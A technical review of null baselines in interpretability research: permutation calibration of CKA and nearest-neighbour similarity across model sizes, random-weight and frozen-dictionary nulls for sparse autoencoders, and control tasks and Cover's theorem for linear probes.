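The Pythia result also counts against part of the forecast, because the prediction for the confirmatory test was a clear drop in the trend. The thresholds, however, could be forecast. Combined with the raw scores, the forecast thresholds gave a definite order after calibration for 352 of 357 Pythia comparisons and for 30 of the 34 comparisons involving the largest OpenLLaMA model, and all of those orders were correct. The participation ratios of separate models therefore predict how much calibration will subtract,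 but whether a trend remains also depends on how fast the raw score grows.

The most striking result is the LLaMA-1 reversal from 0.68 to −0.85, but it rests on only three model sizes. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect ranking by size has a one in six chance of arising by accident. Averaging over 17 vision models doesn't increase the number of language models. Width and depth also increase together in this family, so their effects are hard to separate.

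Another LLaMA-1 result counts against the objection. Shi and colleagues also calibrated every layer pair against its own null before taking the maximum. This restores the growth in the invented example, and they had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign, but it reversed to −0.88. Using a threshold from another layer therefore can't fully explain the results for this family. The best similarity above chance seems to have fallen with size even when each layer pair had its own baseline, which is closer to what Gröger and colleagues would expect.

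Trends at fixed layers favour the objection. Calibration left the sign of the CKA trend unchanged in all four families, at both the middle and the last layer. This comparison involves no search over layers, so each score only has to exceed its own chance level. The sign doesn't measure how strong a trend is, but the unchanged signs show that the loss isn't a general effect of calibrating CKA.

These fixed-layer trends depend on how researchers prepare the activations. The Platonic study clipped extreme values and then scaled each input's activation vector to length 1. With both steps, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without the clipping, they became −1.00 and −0.92, probably because unclipped massive activations dominate the distances between inputs, and do so more in some model sizes than in others. Shuffling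 can't be used to decide which preparation is better, because the observed and shuffled data are prepared the same way. This is a problem for both sides, because omitting the clipping also reverses the neighbour trend that supports the Aristotelian hypothesis.

### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA removes the high baselines from the score itself. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero and adjusts the other entries so that every row again sums to zero. Averaged over all possible shuffles, every off-diagonal entry has the same value, which must be zero because the rows sum to zero. The expected score under random pairing is therefore zero for every pair of layers, whatever their participation ratios, so using many dimensions does not by itself raise a layer pair's threshold.

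If high baselines in some layers cause the loss of the CKA trend, calibration should have little effect on debiased CKA. Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the maximum changed the debiased CKA trend by at most 0.06 in each of the four families, about as little as for mKNN. This is good evidence that the changes in ordinary CKA come from uneven baselines rather than from the search over layers itself.

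It also conflicts with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues found for unbiased CKA, which uses the same correction apart from a small constant in the denominator. Gröger and colleagues pooled all the language models and ranked them by capability, which mixes growth within families with differences between them. Shi and colleagues ranked models by size within one family. This difference in method might explain the conflict, though the gap is very large. Computing both kinds of trend from one set of scores would show whether it does.

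### Larger evaluation sets and finer neighbourhoods

The number of inputs can also change a trend through more than the baseline. With mKNN, it affects which similarities the score measures. Among 1,024 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a lighthouse might include a church tower and a harbour wall. Among a million, all ten could be lighthouses photographed from the same angle, while the nearest captions might describe lighthouses on the same stretch of coast. Each model's neighbours would be closer matches than before, but the two models would have fewer neighbours in common.

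*Back into Plato's Cave* measured this effect. It kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, mKNN between the vision model DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million samples. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The score stayed stable when k was always 1% of the collection.

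With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, stronger language models were clearly more similar to DINOv2. This size trend disappeared with ten neighbours among a million inputs, but returned when k, the number of neighbours, rose to 1% of the million. A researcher could therefore report a size trend or none from the same models, depending on k and the size of the collection.

Correcting for chance changes the scores by less than 0.01 at any of these sizes, so it doesn't help. Even the score of 0.008 among 15 million samples is about 12,000 times its chance level. *Back into Plato's Cave* argues that this ratio is irrelevant, because two identical representations would give the same neighbours at every scale.

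The more useful comparison was a positive control using models of the same modality. As the collection grew to a million, the overlap of single nearest neighbours stayed at 0.59 to 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and at 0.35 to 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Models of the same modality can therefore agree on close neighbours in a dense collection. The fall in overlap between vision and language models also appeared with other models, with layers chosen separately for each collection size, and with new captions of around 500 words.

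Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale. Ten neighbours are a smaller fraction of a larger set, so the boundary between neighbours and non-neighbours moves closer to each input. They prove that the expected loss of overlap is approximately the number of neighbours that the second model moves across this boundary, divided by k. The proof assumes that, given the first model's distances from an input, the second model's distances vary independently of one another. A small difference between the two models' distances can swap two inputs near the boundary, and a denser set has more inputs there.

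They then measured mKNN on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. As the sets grew, the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. At equal k/n, where n is the set size, scores at k = 100 were within 4% of those at k = 10, while scores at k = 1 differed by up to 19%. Scores from evaluation sets of different sizes can therefore be compared at a fixed k/n, provided that k isn't too small.

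The two groups agree on most of this. *Back into Plato's Cave* also treats a fixed k in a growing collection as an increasingly fine test. But the change of scale doesn't explain why some pairs of models fail the finer test and others pass it. When Shi and colleagues doubled the number of inputs, mKNN fell by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between language models that differed only in their training seed. The change of scale was the same for every pair, so the extra loss between vision and language models comes from a difference between their representations. This supports the claim that those representations agree on broad categories much more than on fine detail.

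This affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, because ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs make up the nearest 1%, a fairly broad neighbourhood. *Back into Plato's Cave* suggests that the local similarity that survived calibration and the global similarity that disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap. This interpretation needs an explanation for why calibration removed only the global similarity, and CKA's uneven baselines are a possible one.

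### Spanning trees under the same calibration

In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raised a different challenge to the Aristotelian hypothesis. It points out that mKNN is local and CKA is global, but also that mKNN checks only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA depends on numerical values. Either difference could explain the contrast between their trends.

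To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distance values. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. If towns A and B are 1 km apart, C and D are 1 km apart, and B and C are 10 km apart, the tree consists of the links A–B, C–D and B–C. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. A second version gives less credit for a shared link if its length differs between the models.

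After permutation calibration, spanning-tree overlap generally rose with model capacity, as mKNN did. When the score also required similar lengths, the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

Under the stricter length requirements, a small difference in length removes almost all of a link's credit. The credit is exp(−|log(a/b)|/t), where a and b are the link's lengths in the two models, each relative to the model's typical large distance, and t is a tolerance. A 10% difference in length leaves a credit of 0.91 at t = 1, but only 0.00007 at t = 0.01. At t = 0.0001, the strictest setting, a 1% difference removes practically all credit. Scores this close to zero can vary little with model size. Running the measure on two sizes of one vision model would show whether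 even closely related networks can meet these requirements.

Shi and colleagues question whether tree overlap is a global measure. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the input to the rest. In the towns example, A–B and C–D are nearest-neighbour links, and only B–C depends on the wider layout. On 136 pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1.

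Nearest-neighbour links make up 88% of the common links, but they also make up 84% to 85% of each tree. The share would be close to 88% even if models agreed equally often on nearest-neighbour links and long links. Nearest-neighbour links therefore dominate the score, but the 88% isn't evidence that models disagree about the long links.

For the long links alone, Shi and colleagues found overlap above the permutation null in 93% of pairs at the middle layer and in all pairs at the last layer. Models therefore share some structure beyond their nearest neighbours, as the spanning-tree paper claims. It is unresolved whether they share more of it as they grow. The BLOOMZ trend at the last layer was 0.57 (p = 0.23 after correction for multiple tests).

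Another measurement by Shi and colleagues weakens the idea that models agree on relations and differ only in how they scale distances. If vision and language models ranked all distances in the same order, some increasing curve would convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such a curve to every pair of models, and it explained a median of about 0.1% or less of the mismatch that a straight line left unexplained. The models therefore also disagree about which inputs are further apart.

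### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The dispute about CKA calls for a best-match score that has an even baseline and isn't inflated by the search. Researchers could choose the best pair of layers on half of the inputs and compute debiased CKA for that pair on the other half. If the two halves are independent, the score would average zero for unrelated models, whichever layers the search had picked. If the score rose with size in several families, calibrating the maximum had hidden a real trend. If it stayed flat, Gröger and colleagues would be right about CKA, and the evidence wouldn't depend on the threshold. The test would need families with more than three sizes, and results both with and without clipping.

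A rising trend in CKA wouldn't show that models agree on the whole arrangement of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA on a large set of labelled photographs. Vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the CKA between two vision models, but only 51% to 58% on representational similarity analysis, which ranks all the distances. The paper also reports that after calibration, neither measure continued its earlier trend in newer language models, even on the two benchmarks where the mKNN trend partly continued. This suggests that global similarity has stopped growing, at least for the vision models and captions used.

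For neighbours, the informative experiment is to plot the size trend at several values of k/n, from 1% down to a few millionths, alongside the same curves for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. Growth at 1% alone would mean that larger models agree more about categories. Growth at the small values would support convergence on fine detail, although the results from a million samples are currently evidence against it. For spanning trees, the score should count only the links that don't join an input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up about 15% of each tree, so detecting a trend in them will take more inputs and more model sizes than existing comparisons have used.

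## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers of different sizes

Shuffling the inputs shows whether two models share structure, but not whether either model learned that structure in training. Testing for learning requires an untrained null, such as the same network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this null to sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting interpretable features from language models. In the larger models tested, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. In the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively low, so using that model's null for the larger models would exaggerate what they have learned.

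### Sparse autoencoders and auto-interpretability scores

A single dimension of a language model's hidden state often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as

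x ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m,

where the w's are directions in activation space and nearly all of the z's are zero. An encoder computes the z's from x, and a decoder stores the w's. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction while limiting how many z's can be active. In a TopK SAE, only the k largest stay active at each token.

Each z and its direction form one entry in the SAE's dictionary, and researchers usually call an entry a latent or a feature. The dictionary is much larger than the model's width, and the ratio between them is the expansion factor. A model with a width of 4,096 and an expansion factor of 64 has 262,144 entries in its SAE's dictionary.

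No one can label that many entries by hand, so researchers use language models. An explainer model reads the passages where an entry was most active and writes a short description, such as "words for sizes". A judge model then tests the description on other passages. In "fuzzing", researchers mark the words that activated the entry in some passages and different words in others, and the judge uses the description to predict which passages are marked correctly. In "detection", the passages are unmarked, and the judge predicts which ones activate the entry.

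Heap and colleagues score these predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing therefore gives 0.5. The SAE's auto-interpretability score is the average AUROC over a sample of its entries.

A high score means that a short description predicts where an entry is active. An entry active only on the word "papers" can score nearly perfectly even in an untrained network, because the network gives the same word the same input vector each time.

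### Random weights as a null

Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2018 with saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Some of the maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. If a map looks the same with random weights, it is not evidence of anything the classifier learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises this check into a hypothesis test for any interpretability method. Researchers rerun the whole analysis on random copies of the network, which replace the shuffles in the permutation p-value. The paper tried the test on three probing tasks but not on SAEs. In one task, probes predicted parts of speech from each layer of BERT. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random copies of the network. The other layers also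 carry information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

Applying the test to SAEs takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a new SAE for each random network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one SAE took about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics card. At that rate, training SAEs on the 20 random networks needed for a p-value just under 0.05 would take ten days on one card, for one layer of one model.

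Randomly rotating a layer's activations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, takes almost no computation but doesn't provide a useful null for SAEs. An SAE trained on the rotated activations can learn a rotated dictionary, with every entry active on the same words as before, so the auto-interpretability score would hardly change, whatever the network had learned.

### Four altered versions of each Pythia model

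Heap and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models that differ in size but share their training data. They compared each trained model with four altered versions.

| Version | Word embeddings | Remaining weights | Structure that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | random, as before training | random, as before training | each word has a fixed input vector |
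| Re-randomised with embeddings | new random values | new random values | the same, plus the scale of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | trained | new random values | the same, plus the trained relations between word vectors |
| Random input embeddings | new noise each time a word occurs | trained | no fixed link between words and vectors |

In the two re-randomised versions, each weight matrix was drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix, which preserves the overall size, or norm, of the weights. Training can change these norms a great deal, and they affect how quickly activations grow from layer to layer, so a difference between a trained model and its initial weights could come from scale alone. The re-randomised versions were more like the trained model than the initial weights were, especially in the total activation of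 SAE entries in larger models.

Matching the norms of the random weights to those of the trained weights makes the null stricter, but those norms are themselves a product of training. Only the initial weights have no trace of training, so a full account of what training contributes needs both kinds of random weights.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream using 100 million tokens, with 32 active entries per token and an expansion factor of 64. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. They sampled 100 entries from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and judge descriptions of them.

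The random-weight versions had auto-interpretability scores much closer to those of the trained models than to those of the random-input version. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random-weight curves overlapped across the sampled layers, while the version with random input embeddings scored near chance. Results were similar when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ten times as much text for the 70- and 410-million-parameter models.

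### How the null changes with size

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores effectively separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and their own to model size. Their random networks scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, but as size increased, scores rose for both random and trained networks and the gap between them narrowed. Using the smallest random network as the null for every trained model would therefore make the advantage of training seem to grow with size, although the gap narrows when each model is compared with a random network of its own size.

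Using random input embeddings as the null would hide the same problem. A word's vector then has no stable connection to the word, so the judge can't predict from the text where an entry will be active, and its score stays near 0.5 in models of every size. This null is useful for checking that the explainer and judge don't produce high scores when activity can't be predicted from the text. But interpretability measured against it would seem to grow with size in the random networks too.

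The evidence that the gap narrows is weaker than the evidence that the scores are similar in large models. Heap and colleagues describe the gap in words and plots but don't give the average scores for each size. In their captions for the plots of the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, they also stress how similar the versions are. The gap at small sizes may therefore be modest, and the reported results are not precise enough to justify fitting a curve to it.

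With 100 entries per SAE, small differences are also hard to detect. If the scores of individual entries had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.02. Even if training really raised the average score by 0.03, the difference could easily go unnoticed in a single comparison. "Similar" here means only that the averages are close.

### The confound of dictionary size

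The expansion factor was fixed at 64, so wider models got larger dictionaries. The dictionary grew from 32,768 entries in the smallest Pythia model, which has 512 dimensions, to 262,144 in the largest, which has 4,096. With 32 active entries per token, the average entry was active on one token in 1,024 in the smallest model and one in 8,192 in the largest.

Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rose with model size in both trained and random networks because more specific dictionary entries may be easier to describe. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the smallest model's dictionary couldn't give each token its own entry, while the largest model's dictionary had about five entries per token. If they are right, the rise in the random networks' scores would come partly from the SAEs, a problem that also affects scaling laws for the number of features.

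Two checks within single models count against this explanation. In the 160-million-parameter model, Heap and colleagues varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128, which increased the dictionary from 12,288 entries, well below the vocabulary size, to 98,304, well above it. The evaluation scores stayed stable. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they tried an expansion factor of only 2, with four active entries per token. Reconstruction was clearly worse than with the default SAEs, but the auto-interpretability scores were similar.

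Another possible cause of the trend is width. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, which is 0.044 at width 512 and 0.016 at width 4,096. The vectors for different words therefore interfere less in a wider random network, and an SAE may find them easier to separate. Training two sets of SAEs on every Pythia model, one with 32,768 entries and one with 64 entries per dimension, would show how much of the trend remains at a fixed dictionary size. Depth would still vary between the models.

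### Loss recovered and targeted probe perturbation

Some standard SAE scores can't be compared between trained and random networks at all. One is loss recovered, which measures how well a model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, define it as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀),

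where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If the three losses of a trained model are 3.00, 3.35 and 10.00, the score is 0.95.

A random network predicts text badly whether or not its activations are set to zero. Spreading the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. If a random network has a normal loss of 10.90 and a loss of 10.85 with its activations set to zero, a reconstruction loss of 10.88 gives a score of 0.6, and one of 10.84 gives −0.2. The denominator, the difference between the first two losses, is so small that trivial changes in reconstruction loss greatly change the score, and in this example the better prediction gets the lower score. Heap and colleagues therefore say that this score is meaningful only for the trained model.

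Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) has a less obvious problem. It tests whether an SAE stores different concepts in different entries. Researchers train a probe for each class in a set, such as professions, and find the entries that matter most to each probe. TPP is high if setting one probe's entries to zero reduces that probe's accuracy much more than the accuracy of the others.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the random and final versions of Pythia-1B in a March 2025 update to *SAEBench* (2024), their online announcement of the benchmark of the same name. The SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher, except on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn that probes on the random network start with much lower accuracy, which can make TPP comparisons misleading. For example, losing 10 percentage points removes less than a quarter of a probe's advantage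 over chance if it starts at 95%, but two fifths if it starts at 75%.

TPP has problems even when the network stays the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked SAEBench scores during SAE training on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. When the test removed 500 entries, TPP fell as training continued. A score that tends to be higher for less trained SAEs is a poor basis for any comparison with a random network.

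The other results from Pythia-1B partly support SAEs against the findings of Heap and colleagues. Many of the SAEBench tests measure whether an SAE captures a particular concept, such as a person's profession, whereas auto-interpretability counts any entry that a description can predict. Random networks can do well on auto-interpretability by tracking single words but still represent professions poorly. However, Karvonen and colleagues advise caution because they designed most of the tests to compare SAEs on the same model. A higher score on the trained network may also reflect how much information its activations contain rather than how well the SAE separates that information. A comparison at one model size also can't show whether the trained network's advantage grows with size.

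### Token entropy across layers

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate trained from random networks. For each SAE entry, they took the passages where it was most active and added up its activation on each distinct token. They divided each sum by the total to get proportions pᵢ, then computed the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. An entry that is active on only one distinct token has an entropy of zero. With logarithms in base 2, an entry whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

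In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent features that many different words can express. In the random-weight versions, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. For example, in one re-randomised version of the largest model, an entry at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in the names of a university town, a company and a comic-book hero. The explainer described it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". In the trained model, an entry at layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

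Entropy has to be read together with the auto-interpretability score, because high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. Random input embeddings gave consistently high entropy because their features were spread over many tokens without any pattern. In the largest model, features from the random-weight network that were active on more tokens tended to have worse descriptions, whereas the trained network also had features that were active on many tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

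The share of autoencoder entries that have both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score would be a better measure of learned features than the average score. Researchers could compute this share for each Pythia model and for random-weight versions of the same model. Entries from random-weight models rarely have both properties, so their share might stay low as model size increases, but this needs to be measured.

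### Whether random networks preserve real structure

These results may arise because SAEs on random networks find real structure that comes from the text. Text is already sparse, since each position holds only one word from a large vocabulary and most topics come up rarely. A random network could pass this sparse structure on to its activations, where an SAE would correctly recover it.

Heap and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this possibility. Suppose an input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of features with only a few large values, D holds their directions and ε is a small amount of noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

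Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The random layer changes the directions of the features in z but not the features themselves, so an SAE can still recover them after the layer if the new directions are distinct enough. Real transformers also apply nonlinear functions and mix information from different positions, but the residual stream carries each word's own vector from layer to layer. This is consistent with the many single-word entries in the random networks.

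Random networks may also create sparse structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data built from sparse features through a small random network, along with Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs represented the structured data with far fewer active entries than the noise before the network, but the difference was much smaller afterward. This suggests that the outputs of random networks can look fairly sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

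The reply is a convincing defence of SAEs as descriptions of activations. If an entry activates on the word "papers", a description that mentions "papers" is correct whether or not the network has been trained. But the reply doesn't support using the same score as evidence of learned computation, since an untrained network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores don't show that SAEs capture learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to capture them.

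How much structure the null preserves also depends on the data. Earlier work on chess transformers found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare the way specific words are. Random networks may therefore be an especially demanding null for language.

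For the same reason, the difference between a trained network's score and a random one's doesn't measure how much the trained network learned. Training could replace single-word features that are easy to describe with abstract ones that are harder to describe, which would lower the average score even as the network learned more. If this happens more in larger models, their more complex features would partly explain why the gap narrows. Auto-interpretability scores can't distinguish this explanation from a lack of learned features, but token entropy might help.

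### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained network and limit what the SAE can learn, using three versions of this null. The null tests a different explanation, that a large dictionary of nearly random directions would score well on any activations.

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each entry is active stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
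- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best frozen versions came close to a fully trained SAE. On auto-interpretability, measured here as the judge's accuracy on a balanced test, the frozen versions scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. On sparse probing, which measures how well the single most relevant entry identifies a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. Causal editing swaps entries between tokens such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change which country the model places Paris in, without changing the language it associates with the city.

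These scores come from different frozen versions. The version with a frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the one with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. Taking the best score on each test therefore makes random dictionaries look better than any single version does.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it may seem, so the fully frozen decoder gives a cleaner null. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any entry, but an entry can learn part of a feature without pointing exactly at it. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This leaves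 room for substantial learning, and the editing score did fall from 0.73 to 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95.

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data as a positive control. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and trained four types of SAE on them. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but the same three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. On real activations, where the true features are unknown, frozen versions of TopK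 SAEs were also competitive with fully trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B to see whether the results held there. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK, one of the SAE types they tested. For each score, it shows the best frozen version.

| | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
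|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.887 | 0.805 |
| Variance explained, best frozen | 0.785 | 0.812 | 0.699 |
| Sparse probing, fully trained | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Sparse probing, best frozen | 0.692 | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| Causal editing, fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Causal editing, best frozen | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |

The editing scores for Gemma's layer 19 and for Llama are of little use in judging frozen SAEs, because even the fully trained SAEs hardly succeeded at editing there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that changed nothing would get 0 on the first part and about 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5, and the fully trained SAEs barely exceed that at both layers. Only layer 12 of Gemma offers a useful comparison.

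Across both models and two types of SAE, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Where they didn't, the tests may have been too noisy to detect a difference. When Chanin ran the single-entry probing test five times on one unchanged SAE, the scores varied so much that a difference between two single runs would need to be about 0.035 to be reliable, which is more than the 0.029 gap at layer 12. Averaging over three runs helps, but the fully trained SAEs also varied from one training run to another. In Chanin's audit, a version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five reduced the 0.035 threshold to 0.004.

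Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. The results can't show how the null changes with model size, because Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B come from different developers and have different architectures and training data. Two models would also be too few to establish a trend. The gap in probing is 0.029 at one Gemma layer and 0.048 at the other, compared with 0.014 in Llama. It therefore differs about as much between the two Gemma layers as between Llama and the Gemma layer closer to it.

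## Probes with shuffled labels on wider hidden states

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can fit labels unrelated to the property being studied. This depends on the probe's number of weights, which grows with the model's width. A linear probe for 45 labels has 34,560 weights at width 768 and 184,320 at width 4,096, so a comparison of model sizes usually also compares probes of different sizes.

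### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a null that measures how well a probe can memorise labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The control task keeps the sentences and the 45 tags but gives each distinct word (word type) one random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

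Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. The table gives percentages for probes on the first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
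| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracies on real tags differ by at most 0.3 points, while their selectivity ranges from 4.5 to 33. The probe with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. An untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings reached 96.3%, almost the same accuracy as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies on word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer and the untrained one. The same shortcut could affect a comparison between a small and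 a large model.

A researcher who always chooses the most selective probe can miss information that a model holds. On a second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. The probe with the hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe can't extract.

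### Cover's theorem

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many two-class labellings of n points in d dimensions a linear classifier can fit. The points must be in general position, which here means that any d of them are linearly independent. The classifier has no bias term, so it separates the labels with a flat boundary through the origin.

If n is at most d, the classifier can fit every labelling, because n linear equations in d unknown weights then have an exact solution for any targets. For larger n, let C(n, d) be the number of labellings it can fit, and add one more point. Every labelling that was possible before still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, since a slight tilt either way then changes only that point's label. Passing through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom,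 so

C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

Solving this and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives the share that the classifier can fit, which equals the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses produce fewer than d heads. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so either heads or tails, but not both, comes up fewer than d times. The two cases are equally likely, so the share is one half.

For 2,000 training examples, the formula gives the following shares.

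| Width | Share of random labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 768 | about 1 in 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | one half |
| 1,024 | about 86% |
| 4,096 | all |

A probe at width 4,096 can always fit 2,000 random labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy is uninformative at that width. A probe at width 768 can still get many of the labels right but will almost never fit them all, so perfect training accuracy would be remarkable there.

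The theorem counts dimensions regardless of their variance. If a model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and a participation ratio of 15, an unrestricted probe can still use all 4,096, because it can put very large weights on directions that barely vary. A penalty on large weights removes much of this freedom. Repeated vectors also reduce it, because the probe must give identical activations the same prediction.

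### Three accuracies on random labels

"Accuracy on shuffled labels" can refer to three quantities, and they respond differently to width.

| Labels | Examples scored | Accuracy under the null | Effect of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across examples | training examples | between chance and 100% | rises |
| Shuffled across examples | held-out examples | chance | none |
| Random, but fixed for each word type | held-out examples | between chance and nearly 100% | can rise |

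With shuffled labels, training accuracy rises with width even for very simple probes. A mass-mean probe averages the activations of each class and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction. For n training examples with shuffled labels and d independent features of equal variance, its expected training accuracy is about Φ(√(d/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy rises with width because each example contributes to its own class average, and in a wide space this contribution outweighs the noise from all the other examples. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, fit such probes to 1,600 sentences at a time. For that many examples with shuffled labels, the formula gives 76% at width 768 and 95% at width 4,096.

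On held-out sentences, the same shuffled probes would average 50% at either width, because nothing they learned from random labels applies to new examples. Li and Kim score all their probes on held-out sentences. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small networks trained on formal tasks, shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserved the order of labels within each sequence. Its control probes also stayed at baseline. On a task where guessing gives 50%, their average accuracies were between 49.8% and 50.2%, with no difference between layers.

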